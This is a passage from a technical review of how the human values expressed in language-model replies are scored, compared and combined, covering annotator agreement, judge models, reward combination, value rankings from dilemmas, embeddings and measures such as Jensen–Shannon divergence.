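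| Personalised predictor | 0.334 |

Readers disagreed partly because they focused on different parts of a post. In one post, an American football player thanked a primary school teacher. One reader emphasised the thanks and saw caring and dependability, while another emphasised the player's success and saw achievement. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, how strongly readers held the value themselves also helped to predict how much of it they saw in posts.

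The personalised predictor uses such differences. The team first fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average scores for 600 posts on which readers agreed relatively well. To find questions that reveal how readers differ, they had 51 people score the same 30 posts in a preliminary study and applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, to their disagreements. Twenty-five patterns accounted for 86% of the variation. For each pattern, the team took the combination of post and value that represented it most strongly and turned it into a question, such as how far a given post reflects caring. Finally, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, for each value. It predicts the score a person would give a new post from that person's 25 answers and the fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores for the post.

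The predictor's correlation with people's scores is 66% higher than the correlation between two people (0.334 against 0.201). Of that 0.133 gain, 0.093 comes from the extra training on average scores, before any personalisation. The test used new posts, but the training data included the same participants' scores for other posts, so the gain may be smaller for a newcomer who has answered only the 25 questions.

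Errors in individual readers' scores can explain why a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose each reader's scores combine a signal that all readers share with an independent error, whose typical size is the same for every reader. If the correlation between two readers is $r$, the correlation between one reader and the shared signal is $\sqrt{r}$, which is higher because only the reader's scores contain errors. With $r = 0.201$, this gives about 0.45. The formula applies to ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide for ranks, but it suggests that a model could do considerably better than 0.334 without any information about individual readers.

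### Matching the average and agreeing with nobody

A study of a similar task seems more favourable to off-the-shelf models. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by values the person chooses from a library of 78. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, scores how strongly each post reflects a value, from 0 to 2. The team checked these scores by having five people score 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model's scores were 0.45 points from the readers' average, while individual readers were 0.61 points from the average of the other four. The model was closer than individual readers on 10 of the 12 values.

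This result can hold even when agreement between models and people is low. For example, four readers might score a post's benevolence 0, 2, 4 and 6, while a judge model scores it 3.

| Reader's score | Average of the other three | Reader's distance from that average | Reader's distance from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

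On average, each reader's score is 2.67 points from the average of the other readers' scores. The judge's score equals the average of all the readers' scores, so its error is zero, although no reader gave that score. Suppose that readers are just as divided about every other value in the post, and that the judge scores each value close to 3, with small random differences. Its error stays near zero, but its ranking of the values is random, so its Spearman correlation with any reader will be close to zero.

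Something like this may have happened with the posts that Epstein and colleagues collected. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested GPT-4o on 4,562 of them and found it closer to the readers' average (an error of 0.95) than individual readers were (1.07). In the earlier test, which used Spearman correlation, GPT-4o had done worse than another person. The choice of measure may not explain the whole reversal, because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also put two scored examples in their prompt, while the earlier test used none.

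Rounding also favours the model in the comparison by Kolluri and colleagues. They describe rounding the five readers' average to a whole number before comparing the model with it, but not rounding the average of the other four when they compare an individual reader with it. Suppose five readers score a post 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average rounds to 0, so a model that answers 0 has no error. Each reader who answered 0 is still 0.25 points from the average of the other four, and the average error of all five readers is 0.4. Epstein and colleagues describe the same procedure for their trained model, which had an error of 0.76 against 1.11 for individuals. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe using the unrounded average, and they found a smaller advantage for the model.

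Low error is also easy to achieve on values that seldom appear. In the data from Epstein and colleagues, readers' average score for dominance was 0.47 on posts selected as likely to express it and 0.37 on the rest. A labeller that always answered 0 would therefore be about 0.4 points from the readers' average, while the trained model's error was 0.57. This comparison is rough because the averages cover all the posts and the error covers only those kept for testing. Anyone who reports that a judge comes closer to the average than people do should also report the error of a judge that gives every text the same score.

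### Which values models confuse

An average error doesn't show whether a judge has mistaken one value for another. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* by asking which of Schwartz's ten basic values a text expresses most clearly. Two people labelled each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. They chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts (kappa = 0.582).

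The texts were probably clearer than a random sample. The team had two models label about 43,000 texts, kept the third of them on which the models agreed, and then took the highest-scoring texts for each value. The models' shared label became the reference, and at least one of the two human readers chose it for 95% of these texts.

The team then tested 20 other models. The models' first choice matched the reference label 68% of the time, and their top three choices included it 89% of the time. In about half of the errors, the model chose a value next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected from how often the models used each label overall. For some pairs of values, the models also mistook one for the other much more often than the reverse.

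| Value in the text | Value the models chose | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

One-way errors are worse for measurement because they don't cancel out over many texts. A judge that often mislabels universalism as benevolence will overstate the benevolence of any model that tends to recommend helping strangers. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B made this error on 80% of the universalism texts, while Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model, made most of the common errors fairly rarely. The prompt gave the models only the names of the values, whereas the human readers had definitions and examples. Adding definitions to the prompt might prevent some of the errors, and a developer could easily test that.

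### Checks on advice and on finer scores

Advice from a language model may be easier to label than a social media post because it usually recommends something. Rakshit and colleagues score such advice with a system called ValueJudge. One model lists the values that the advice relies on, and a second labels each of them as encouraged (+1), discouraged (−1) or discussed without a clear recommendation (0). A value that the first model doesn't list gets no number, so irrelevant values aren't confused with neutral ones.

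Two people labelled 240 texts in the same way. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 on the full set of labels, with absence counted as a label, though an appendix gives 0.81 for both. ValueJudge's kappa against the labels they settled on together was 0.62, which makes it noticeably less reliable than a second person.

The team also revised the definitions after comparing the judge's labels with human ones. Advice now counts as benevolence only if it clearly puts the welfare of a specific close person first, and general kindness or politeness is not enough. Such rules probably raise agreement by settling borderline cases in advance, but they also narrow what the score means. A user who thinks of benevolence as general kindness would disagree with many of the labels, even if the judge applied the definition consistently.

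ValueNet's three labels couldn't test the finer differences between VALUEFLOW's scores, so Kim and colleagues had 25 human evaluators give 2,000 scores from −10 to +10 and make 1,500 ranking judgments. VALUEFLOW's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for direct ratings from four judge models. When the evaluators chose which of two texts better expressed a value, their choice matched the order of VALUEFLOW's scores 85.3% of the time.

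When the human choice matched the scores, the two texts were 6.44 points apart on average, compared with 2.80 points when it didn't. (The paper's text reverses these figures, but the order in its table fits the team's conclusion that disagreements are concentrated in ambiguous pairs.) The average gap across all pairs was therefore about 5.9 points, so many of the comparisons were probably easy. The 85.3% agreement rate is good evidence that a text scored +8 supports a value more than one scored +2, but weaker evidence that a text scored +5 supports it more than one scored +3.

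In another task, the evaluators sorted texts into six bands of intensity. They chose the same band as VALUEFLOW for 60.8% of the texts, and the same or a neighbouring band for 86.7%. Kim and colleagues don't report how closely the evaluators agreed with each other, which makes the error of 1.4 points hard to judge. It would be excellent if two people typically differed by 3 points, but would leave much room for improvement if they differed by half a point.

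### Why agreement varies so much

Two more studies help explain the range of results. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, asked people whether a model's reply committed a specific violation from a written list. Pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time. Agreement was low in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), which asked six experts in ethnographic analysis to identify the most prominent values in 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389. This measure corrects for chance, as kappa does, and works with any number of readers.

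| Study | Texts | What readers decided | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Model replies | Whether a reply committed one named violation | Kappa 0.76 |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Model advice and reasoning | Which of ten values were present, and whether the text encouraged them | Kappa 0.75 and 0.81 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Short texts on which two models agreed | Which one of ten values was clearest | Kappa 0.58 |
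| Kostina and colleagues | Two-hour interviews | Which values were most prominent | Alpha 0.39 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Posts from real feeds | How strongly each of 19 values appeared | Spearman 0.20 |

The measures differ, so the last column isn't a strict ranking. But agreement seems to fall as the question becomes more open and the texts less selected. Readers have little to interpret in a yes-or-no question about one violation, but when they score 19 values from 0 to 6, they can disagree about which values are present, how strong each one is and where one ends and the next begins.

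Forcing readers to choose a single value removes disagreement about strength, but it creates disagreement about texts that express two values equally. If the savings reply supports both benevolence and universalism, two readers who understand it the same way may still choose different labels. This probably happened in the Russian study, where nearly every text had at least one reader who chose the reference label, but only 61% had two.

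Training readers seems to improve agreement less than one might expect. Agreement was low among participants in the study of social media posts, who had practised and passed a test, and among the experts who read the interviews. Detailed rules for borderline cases may improve agreement more than general instruction in Schwartz's theory, which is consistent with the high agreement on model advice. To test this directly, researchers could give the same readers the same texts with a yes-or-no question, a forced choice and a 0–6 scale, then repeat this with stricter definitions.

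Without a test, a developer shouldn't assume that a judge that agrees with people on one kind of text will also agree with them on another. A small check may also be misleading. In *EUDAIMONIA*, each pair of readers shared only 30 replies, and kappa was 0.93 for one pair and 0.63 for another.

### Averaging readers or keeping them apart

When readers disagree, the usual response is to average their scores. This makes sense if the disagreement comes from carelessness or random differences in how people use the scale, since such errors tend to cancel. In the study of social media posts, an individual's scores correlated better with the average of the other readers' scores than with one other reader's scores, and the correlation tended to rise with the number of readers. An average also gives a developer one number for comparing two models.

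Averaging is harder to defend when readers understand the text differently. Scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 have the same average as four scores of 3, which hides the disagreement in the first group. Epstein and colleagues provide some evidence that part of the disagreement is systematic. A person's 25 answers about some posts improved predictions of that person's scores for other posts, which would not be expected if the disagreement were only random error. The improvement over the trained GPT-4o was modest, from 0.294 to 0.334, so the rest of the disagreement may be random or may depend on something the questions missed. Asking the same people to score the same posts again a few weeks later would help to distinguish these explanations.

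A model can also predict scores for groups of similar judgments, instead of a single average or a separate score for each person. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group individual judgments that reflect similar values, for example by the reasons people gave for them. One person's judgments of different texts can therefore fall into different groups. They then train a model to give calibrated probabilities for each group. If the model gives a 70% chance that readers in a group will see support for a value, about 70% of that group's judgments should be that the value is supported. Parappan and Henao report better predictions and calibration than existing methods across several datasets. But when the groups are based on people's reasons, a judgment can't be assigned to a group without the reader's reasons for it, so for a text that nobody has read yet, a developer could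 only produce a separate prediction for each group.

Another option is to predict where readers will disagree and collect more scores only there. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding the divisive arguments in a set that four people had labelled for values. Training a model to predict disagreement directly gave an F1 score of up to 0.80 (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds, and 1 is perfect). Predicting each person's labels and then checking whether they differed gave 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the team could balance the training data only for the direct method. Still, small errors in predicting each person's labels can easily create false disagreements or hide real ones.

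A model's own inconsistency is a poor guide to where experts disagree. Kostina and colleagues tested whether the values on which a model's answers changed most between prompts were also those on which the experts disagreed most. The correlation was only 0.46 for the best of four models. Two of the models also varied less across prompts than the experts varied among themselves, so anyone relying on those models' consistency would have thought the interviews were clearer than the experts found them.

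Whether to use average or individual scores depends on what the score is for. A developer comparing the benevolence of two models can use averages if the spread of readers' scores is also recorded. Six readers per text give only an imprecise estimate of that spread, so it makes sense to add readers where a model predicts disagreement. A service that adapts to one person has more reason to predict that person's own scores, because a reply that the average reader finds mildly benevolent may not seem benevolent to that person. The service must persuade its users to answer calibration questions, and it should check that the personalised scores predict their judgments better than the average does.

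## Recording several values together

A developer who has scored the savings reply for benevolence, hedonism and security can keep the three scores separate or combine them, usually as a weighted sum. Like a reward model's score, this sum can be the same for opposite replies. Changing the weights changes which replies tie but does not prevent ties.

The weights also fix every trade-off in advance. With a weight of 0.6 on benevolence and 0.4 on hedonism, a gain of 3 points in hedonism always makes up for a loss of 2 points in benevolence. This may be acceptable when the loss takes a reply from very generous to fairly generous, and unacceptable when it takes a reply from slightly unkind to cruel, but a weighted sum treats the two losses alike.

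Some replies can't win under any weights. Suppose a model could give one of three answers to the savings question.

| Reply (illustrative scores) | Benevolence | Hedonism | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give it all away" | 8 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| "Buy the watch" | 0 | 8 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| "Buy a cheaper watch and give away the rest" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

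If the weights add up to 1, the compromise totals 3 and at least one of the other replies totals 4 or more, so a developer who wants the compromise needs a different rule, such as choosing the reply whose lowest score is highest.

### Decisions and training need an ordering

A vector alone often doesn't determine which reply to send. The compromise scores higher than "give it all away" on hedonism and lower on benevolence, so neither reply is better on both. A chatbot still has to send one of them, and a training program has to make some replies more likely than others. Both tasks require ranking the replies, which a total score makes possible.

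*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines how Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, uses total scores. The model writes a group of replies to one prompt. A program adds up each reply's scores, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training then makes replies with positive results more likely.

Suppose each reply can earn one point for benevolence and one for security, and the totals are standardised within a group of two replies. If one reply earns nothing and the other earns one point, the standardised totals are −0.71 and +0.71. They are the same if the better reply earns both points, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Liu and colleagues standardise each score separately before adding, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the better reply earns both points.

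Liu and colleagues' method still adds the standardised scores together, so some ties remain. Suppose that in a group of three replies, two earn only the benevolence point and the third earns only the security point. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Standardising each value separately gives +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 for benevolence and the exact opposites for security, so with equal weights the sums are all zero, although Liu and colleagues offer this as a case that their method would distinguish.

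The practical gains also vary. Liu and colleagues report better results than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, including up to 6.3% higher accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) also compared the two methods. With three rewards, standardising each reward separately raised average accuracy on new problems from 0.397 to 0.446. With four rewards, the plain sum did slightly better in both recorded runs (0.521 and 0.517, against 0.517 and 0.515). These rewards were for qualities such as accuracy, format and length, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on value scores.

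Standardising doesn't avoid the choice of weights either. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that it is an implicit form of weighting. Even explicit weights may not produce the intended priority. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. They got better results with a threshold, where the easy goal earns points only when the reply reaches a minimum score on the hard one. For the savings question, a developer could count hedonism only in replies that score at least 0 for benevolence.

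It therefore makes sense to store the vector and compute a total only when a decision requires one. The total doesn't contain enough information to recover the vector, so someone who stores only the total can't apply different weights later.

### Survey ratings and centring

The most familiar value vectors come from questionnaires. A scoring guide from GESIS, a German social science institute, covers a 21-item version of Schwartz's survey. It has two items for each of the ten values, plus a third for universalism. The answer codes run from 1 for the closest resemblance to 6 for "not like me at all", so a researcher has to reverse them to make higher scores mean greater importance.

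GESIS also recommends centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each score. Suppose one person rates four values 6, 5, 5 and 4, and another rates them 4, 3, 3 and 2. Their averages are 5 and 3, so both people end up with the same centred vector:

$$(6,5,5,4) - 5 = (4,3,3,2) - 3 = (+1,\,0,\,0,\,-1)$$

Centring removes the first person's generally higher ratings. Those ratings may reflect only a habit of choosing high numbers in surveys, but if all four values really do matter more to this person, centring discards real information. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

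Research on human surveys supports both readings. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* found that centred ratings reproduce Schwartz's circle more closely than raw ones, but also that a person's average rating can itself be meaningful. *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* reviewed explanations for the shared part of people's ratings, including response style, the wish to look good and a general level of motivation, and concluded that none had been proved to be the only cause. Both centring and not centring can bias results. In that paper's simulation, centring tended to increase bias when the values were positively correlated.

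Centring also makes each score depend on all the ratings. If the person with ratings of 6, 5, 5 and 4 raises the last one to 6, the average becomes 5.5 and the centred scores become +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The other three centred scores each fall by half a point, although their ratings haven't changed. A developer who steers a model toward one value and then centres its scores will see the same effect, and could mistake it for the conflict between values that Schwartz's theory predicts. Storing the average with the centred scores prevents this mistake because it lets the developer restore the original ratings.

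Researchers can use vectors of this kind to compare a model with many different people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* groups respondents to the World Values Survey by their ten Schwartz scores, describes each group by its average vector and its share of the sample, and places models on the same map.

A single entry in a vector can combine two quantities: how often a model expresses a value and how strongly it supports that value when it does. *STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling models' values, reports an average score of +0.15 for benevolence across a set of scenarios, on a scale where +1 is full support. The score is low because the method detected benevolence only about 16% of the time. When it did, the average direction was +0.89, which indicates strong support.

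### Priority orders from forced choices

Rating values one at a time and centring the results shows only indirectly which values matter most. In *On the relative importance of personal values*, Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out that Schwartz's theory is about relative importance, and they had people compare values in pairs. Pairwise comparison also works for models and produces a priority order.

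*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents LitmusValues, which ranks a model's values based on its choices in dilemmas. The 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, come mainly from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their own models. In one dilemma, an AI system that monitors research discovers that another AI is overstating how well an experimental medicine works. Reporting this supports truthfulness, while staying silent supports protecting sick children who would die without the medicine.

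Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the dilemmas and listed the values behind each action. Human annotators checked 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas and rated the link between action and value 4.25 out of 5 on average. When the model under test chooses an action, this counts as a win for the values behind it over the values behind the alternative. Chiu and colleagues turn these wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. They then sort the values by rating to get the priority order.

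All the leading models in the study ranked privacy first or second. They differed much more on care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI that teaches creative writing reads a student's essay containing a hidden plea for help about their home life. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert a human, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

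Chiu and colleagues also asked two models directly which value in a pair mattered more. The resulting rankings had almost nothing in common with the rankings from the dilemmas.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between stated order and order from choices | −0.115 | −0.318 |
| Consistency of stated order across five wordings (alpha) | 0.629 | 0.550 |
| Consistency of order from choices across five contexts (alpha) | 0.692 | 0.762 |

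Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked to order the values, but first in the choices they made. The rankings from choices were also more consistent, even though they were compared across different contexts and the stated rankings only across different wordings. Choices are the better source for predicting what a model will do.

The ranking still depends on which dilemmas are used. If most of them set a serious breach of privacy against a small gain in creativity, privacy will often win even for a model that gives both values equal weight. A value can also rise because it often appears alongside a more important one, since every value behind the chosen action gets a win. A single ranking can also combine several different ones. When Chiu and colleagues separated the values by whom they affected, justice ranked 6.9 places higher on average when it affected humans than when it affected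 other AI systems.

A priority order also doesn't show how strongly the model supports or opposes each value. The model may oppose the value in last place, or support it only slightly less than the rest. Elo ratings preserve some information about the gaps between values, which a published ranking from 1 to 16 omits.

In a Q-sort, a method from psychology, participants must rank many statements against one another. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 statements about moral values into nine columns, from −4 for the lowest priority to +4 for the highest. Each column held a fixed number of statements, from 8 at each end to 28 in the middle. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns. Ten runs per model at each of two randomness settings produced 240 sorts.

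Like centring, the fixed columns make every completed sort average zero, which prevents people from rating everything highly. A person who agrees with all 140 statements must still put eight of them at −4, so −4 doesn't indicate opposition.

Zheng and colleagues found three shared viewpoints among the people: Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. A model's average order correlated only weakly with the closest human viewpoint (median 0.14, maximum 0.33). The order also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. For GPT-5.1, average orders from differently worded prompts correlated at 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other, although this check used only three runs per prompt.

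The study's main measure is harder to interpret. It compares the distances between statements, testing whether two statements that are close together in the human data are also close in the model's. For people, these distances come from the three viewpoints. For a model, they come from differences between its ten repeated sorts, which are largely random variation. Two of the Qwen models gave identical sorts every time, so they had no score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sorts were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.997), and the distances in its data had essentially no relation to the human ones (−0.03). This may mean that its priorities are organised differently from people's, or that small random changes reveal little about how a model organises its priorities. The weak correlations between average orders are better evidence of a difference.

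### Learned value spaces

Questionnaires and priority orders start from a list of values, so they miss whatever the list leaves out. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* that lists of 6, 10 or 19 dimensions are too short to describe the values in models' replies. Their alternative, UniVaR, uses a trained model to turn a text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Similar texts get similar numbers, but the individual numbers don't stand for named values.

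To train UniVaR, the team collected 87 values from five earlier theories and surveys and had language models write questions about them. After checking and paraphrasing, they had 21,480 questions, which they translated into 25 languages and put to a range of models. They then translated the answers back into English so that the embedding wouldn't just reflect the language of the answers. This produced about a million question-answer pairs.

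The training treats each combination of a model and a language, such as ChatGPT in French, as having its own values. It moves the embeddings of answers from the same combination closer together and those from different combinations further apart. This works only if the embeddings capture whatever the answers from one combination have in common.

The team tested whether UniVaR could identify which of 127 combinations had produced an answer. Comparing each answer with its nearest known answers identified the right combination 20.4% of the time with UniVaR, against 4.0% with the best ordinary text embedding and 0.8% by guessing. When the team instead trained a simple classifier on each embedding, the gap narrowed to 18.7% against 11.8%. Ordinary embeddings therefore contained much of the identifying information, but it was harder to extract.

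UniVaR may identify the source of an answer partly from the model's style or from how translation changed the answer, rather than from the values expressed. Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested this with questions that have little to do with values, such as requests for computer code. UniVaR's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that style explains only part of its success. On a map of the embeddings, answers in Chinese, Japanese and Korean lie near one another, as do those in German, French and Spanish. UniVaR is useful for finding such patterns, but its dimensions aren't named, so a developer can't pick one out to make a model more benevolent.

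HIVES, the embedding in VALUEFLOW, keeps the named values and also records how they are related. Kim and colleagues arranged Schwartz's values in three levels. For example, caring and dependability are parts of benevolence, and benevolence and universalism both belong to self-transcendence. Seven language models voted on where each training text belonged and whether it supported or opposed the value. People settled most of the unclear placements.

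The first stage of training uses a hierarchical loss, a penalty that is lowest when the similarities between texts match their positions in this hierarchy. For each text $i$ in a batch, the calculation starts with the share of its total similarity that comes from each other text $j$:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of texts $i$ and $j$. At each level of the hierarchy, the loss for text $i$ is the average of $-\ln q_{ij}$ over the texts that match it down to that level and have the same direction. The full loss averages this over all texts in the batch and all levels.

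Suppose a text that supports caring is in a batch with four other supportive texts, one of which also supports caring. At the narrowest level, only that other caring text matches, so its ideal share is 100%. At the middle level, the text supporting dependability also matches, and each ideally gets half. At the broadest level, the text supporting universalism matches too, and each of the three ideally gets a third. The full loss is lowest when each text's share equals the average of its ideal shares at the three levels.

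| Other text in the batch | Narrow level | Middle level | Broad level | Ideal share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports caring | 100% | 50% | 33% | 61% |
| Supports dependability | 0% | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| Supports universalism | 0% | 0% | 33% | 11% |
| Supports power | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training therefore puts texts about the same narrow value closest together and texts about related values at a moderate distance. A text that opposes caring would have an ideal share of 0%, like the text about power, because its direction differs. A second stage of training connects the different theories by moving texts toward 274 shared descriptions of situations, such as stealing food to help a hungry person.

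Kim and colleagues compared HIVES with UniVaR and with the general-purpose embedding they had trained it from. HIVES was over 20% better at placing texts with closer labels nearer together, and the correlation between its similarity scores and the similarity of the labels was over 50% higher. Only HIVES was trained on this hierarchy, so the gains show that it learned the hierarchy but not that the hierarchy is right.

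They also measured how well HIVES separates the values. For each value, they subtracted the average embedding of opposing texts from the average embedding of supporting texts, which gives a direction for the value. The separation between two values is

$$1 - |\cos \alpha|,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions. It is 1 for directions at right angles, 0.5 at 60 degrees, and 0 for directions that are identical or exactly opposite.

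This measure of separation fits poorly with Schwartz's theory, in which neighbouring values should be similar and conflicting values should point in opposite directions. Ten values spaced evenly around a circle would have an average separation of only 0.39. High separation helps when changing one value without affecting others, but it isn't evidence that an embedding has captured how values relate. For scoring and steering, Kim and colleagues returned to broad named values because people can interpret and control them more easily.

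### Profiles in words

A short written description can also record several values, and anyone can read or correct it. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* by Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tests how much of the information in a person's past ratings such a description retains. One language model reads some of these ratings, for example of whether comments are toxic, and writes a profile of the values that might explain them. A second model reads only the profile and predicts how the person will rate new items.

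To measure the information in a profile, the team compared prediction losses. The loss is higher when the second model gave a low probability to the rating that the person chose. Suppose the average loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with the person's past ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The share of useful information that the profile keeps is

$$\frac{1.00 - 0.85}{1.00 - 0.80} = 75\%.$$

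On the four large datasets in the study, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the predictive information in people's past ratings. The past ratings generally gave better predictions than the profiles, so a service that only needs accuracy has reason to use them directly. A high percentage also doesn't mean that people were easy to predict, because their past ratings may have held little predictive information to begin with.

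Profiles predicted ratings better than demographic details did on all but one of the datasets that had both. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation is a strong clue. Sorensen and colleagues also tried assigning each person the closest match from a small set of shared profiles. On two of the large datasets, eight shared profiles worked about as well as a separate one for each person. On the other two, the shared profiles kept much less of the information, perhaps because the disagreements there were more varied.

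A profile in words can include a condition, such as "generous to neighbours, but not while family members are owed money", which a vector of ten numbers can't express. The study didn't need such conditions for its rating tasks. Profiles in words are also less precise, since two models may interpret "generous" differently, and there is no simple way to calculate the distance between two descriptions.

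A record of values can combine words and numbers. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turn survey answers about cultural values into short descriptions and give these to language models to simulate how a population would respond.

### Testing whether the circle helps

Judge models often confuse values that are next to each other on Schwartz's circle. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested whether telling a program about the circle improves its labels. They started with a classifier that gives each of the 19 narrower values a probability for a sentence and normally accepts every value whose probability exceeds a threshold.

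Their decoder chooses the whole set of labels together. It adds up how far each value is above or below its threshold, gives a bonus for pairs of values that are close on the circle and subtracts a penalty for pairs on opposite sides. Suppose a sentence scores 1.0 above the threshold for caring, 0.1 above for dominance and 0.05 below for dependability. The ordinary method would accept caring and dominance. With a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.2, the totals are

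| Labels | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Caring, dominance | 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Caring, dependability | 1.0 − 0.05 + 0.1 | 1.05 |

so the decoder replaces dominance with dependability. Because the bonus and penalty are small, strong evidence for two conflicting values can still override them.

As a control, Yeste and Rosso ran the same decoder on a circle with the values in random order. They measured the results with a "geometry cost", which is lower when mistakes fit Schwartz's circle better.

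| Method | Geometry cost | Accuracy (Macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 0.5634 | 0.2934 |
| Decoder with a randomly ordered circle | 0.5625 | 0.2935 |
| Decoder with Schwartz's order | 0.5480 | 0.2943 |

The true order lowered the cost by 0.0145 more than the random order did, a significant difference in all five training runs. But the cost is itself based on Schwartz's order, so a decoder that favours this order should do better on it than one that favours another, whether or not the circle describes the sentences well. Accuracy against the human labels is the more independent test, and it barely changed. The team had chosen the decoder's settings so that accuracy wouldn't fall, but it didn't rise significantly either.

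Almost all of the reduction in cost also came from one of its three parts, the correlation between how far apart two values are and how often the classifier confuses them. The share of false labels on the opposite side of the circle fell only from 50.9% to 50.7%, while the share close to a correct value rose from 19.1% to 19.5%. The decoder could do little more because only 901 of the 14,569 test sentences expressed more than one value. It changed the labels of about 2.5% of the sentences.

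Using the circle during training was no better. A penalty for mistakes far from the correct value reduced the average distance of errors slightly, but a randomly ordered circle reduced it just as much. Describing the circle in a prompt to a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B, made its labels more consistent with the theory and slightly less accurate. On this evidence, the circle can help someone who wants labels that are consistent with Schwartz's theory, but it doesn't help to find the values that human readers see. (Whether the circle appears inside a model's activations is a separate question.)

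### Comparing two vectors

Once a user and a reply each have a value vector, a developer needs a measure of how well the two vectors match. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report four measures, including Spearman correlation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, and calculate these two for the values relevant to the user's situation. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a reply that is almost entirely about the user's favourite value can get a perfect score.

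Jensen–Shannon divergence checks the proportions. It treats each vector as a set of shares that add up to 1. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gives the formula, for two sets of shares $P$ and $Q$, as

$$JSD(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

where $D(P \parallel M) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 (P_i / M_i)$. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they have nothing in common.

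Suppose a user's shares are 0.5 for benevolence, 0.3 for security and 0.2 for hedonism, and a model produces two possible replies.

| Reply | Benevolence | Security | Hedonism | Spearman (higher is better) | Jensen–Shannon (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.148 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

Reply A has the right order but almost ignores security and hedonism. Reply B swaps those two values but stays close to the user's proportions. For B, the midpoint $M$ is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so

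$$D(P \parallel M) = 0.3 \log_2 \tfrac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.2 \log_2 \tfrac{0.2}{0.25} \approx 0.079 - 0.064 = 0.015,$$

and the other half of the formula gives the same number. Spearman correlation favours A, and Jensen–Shannon divergence favours B. A user who insists that security comes before pleasure may prefer A, while one who wants advice that considers all three will probably prefer B.

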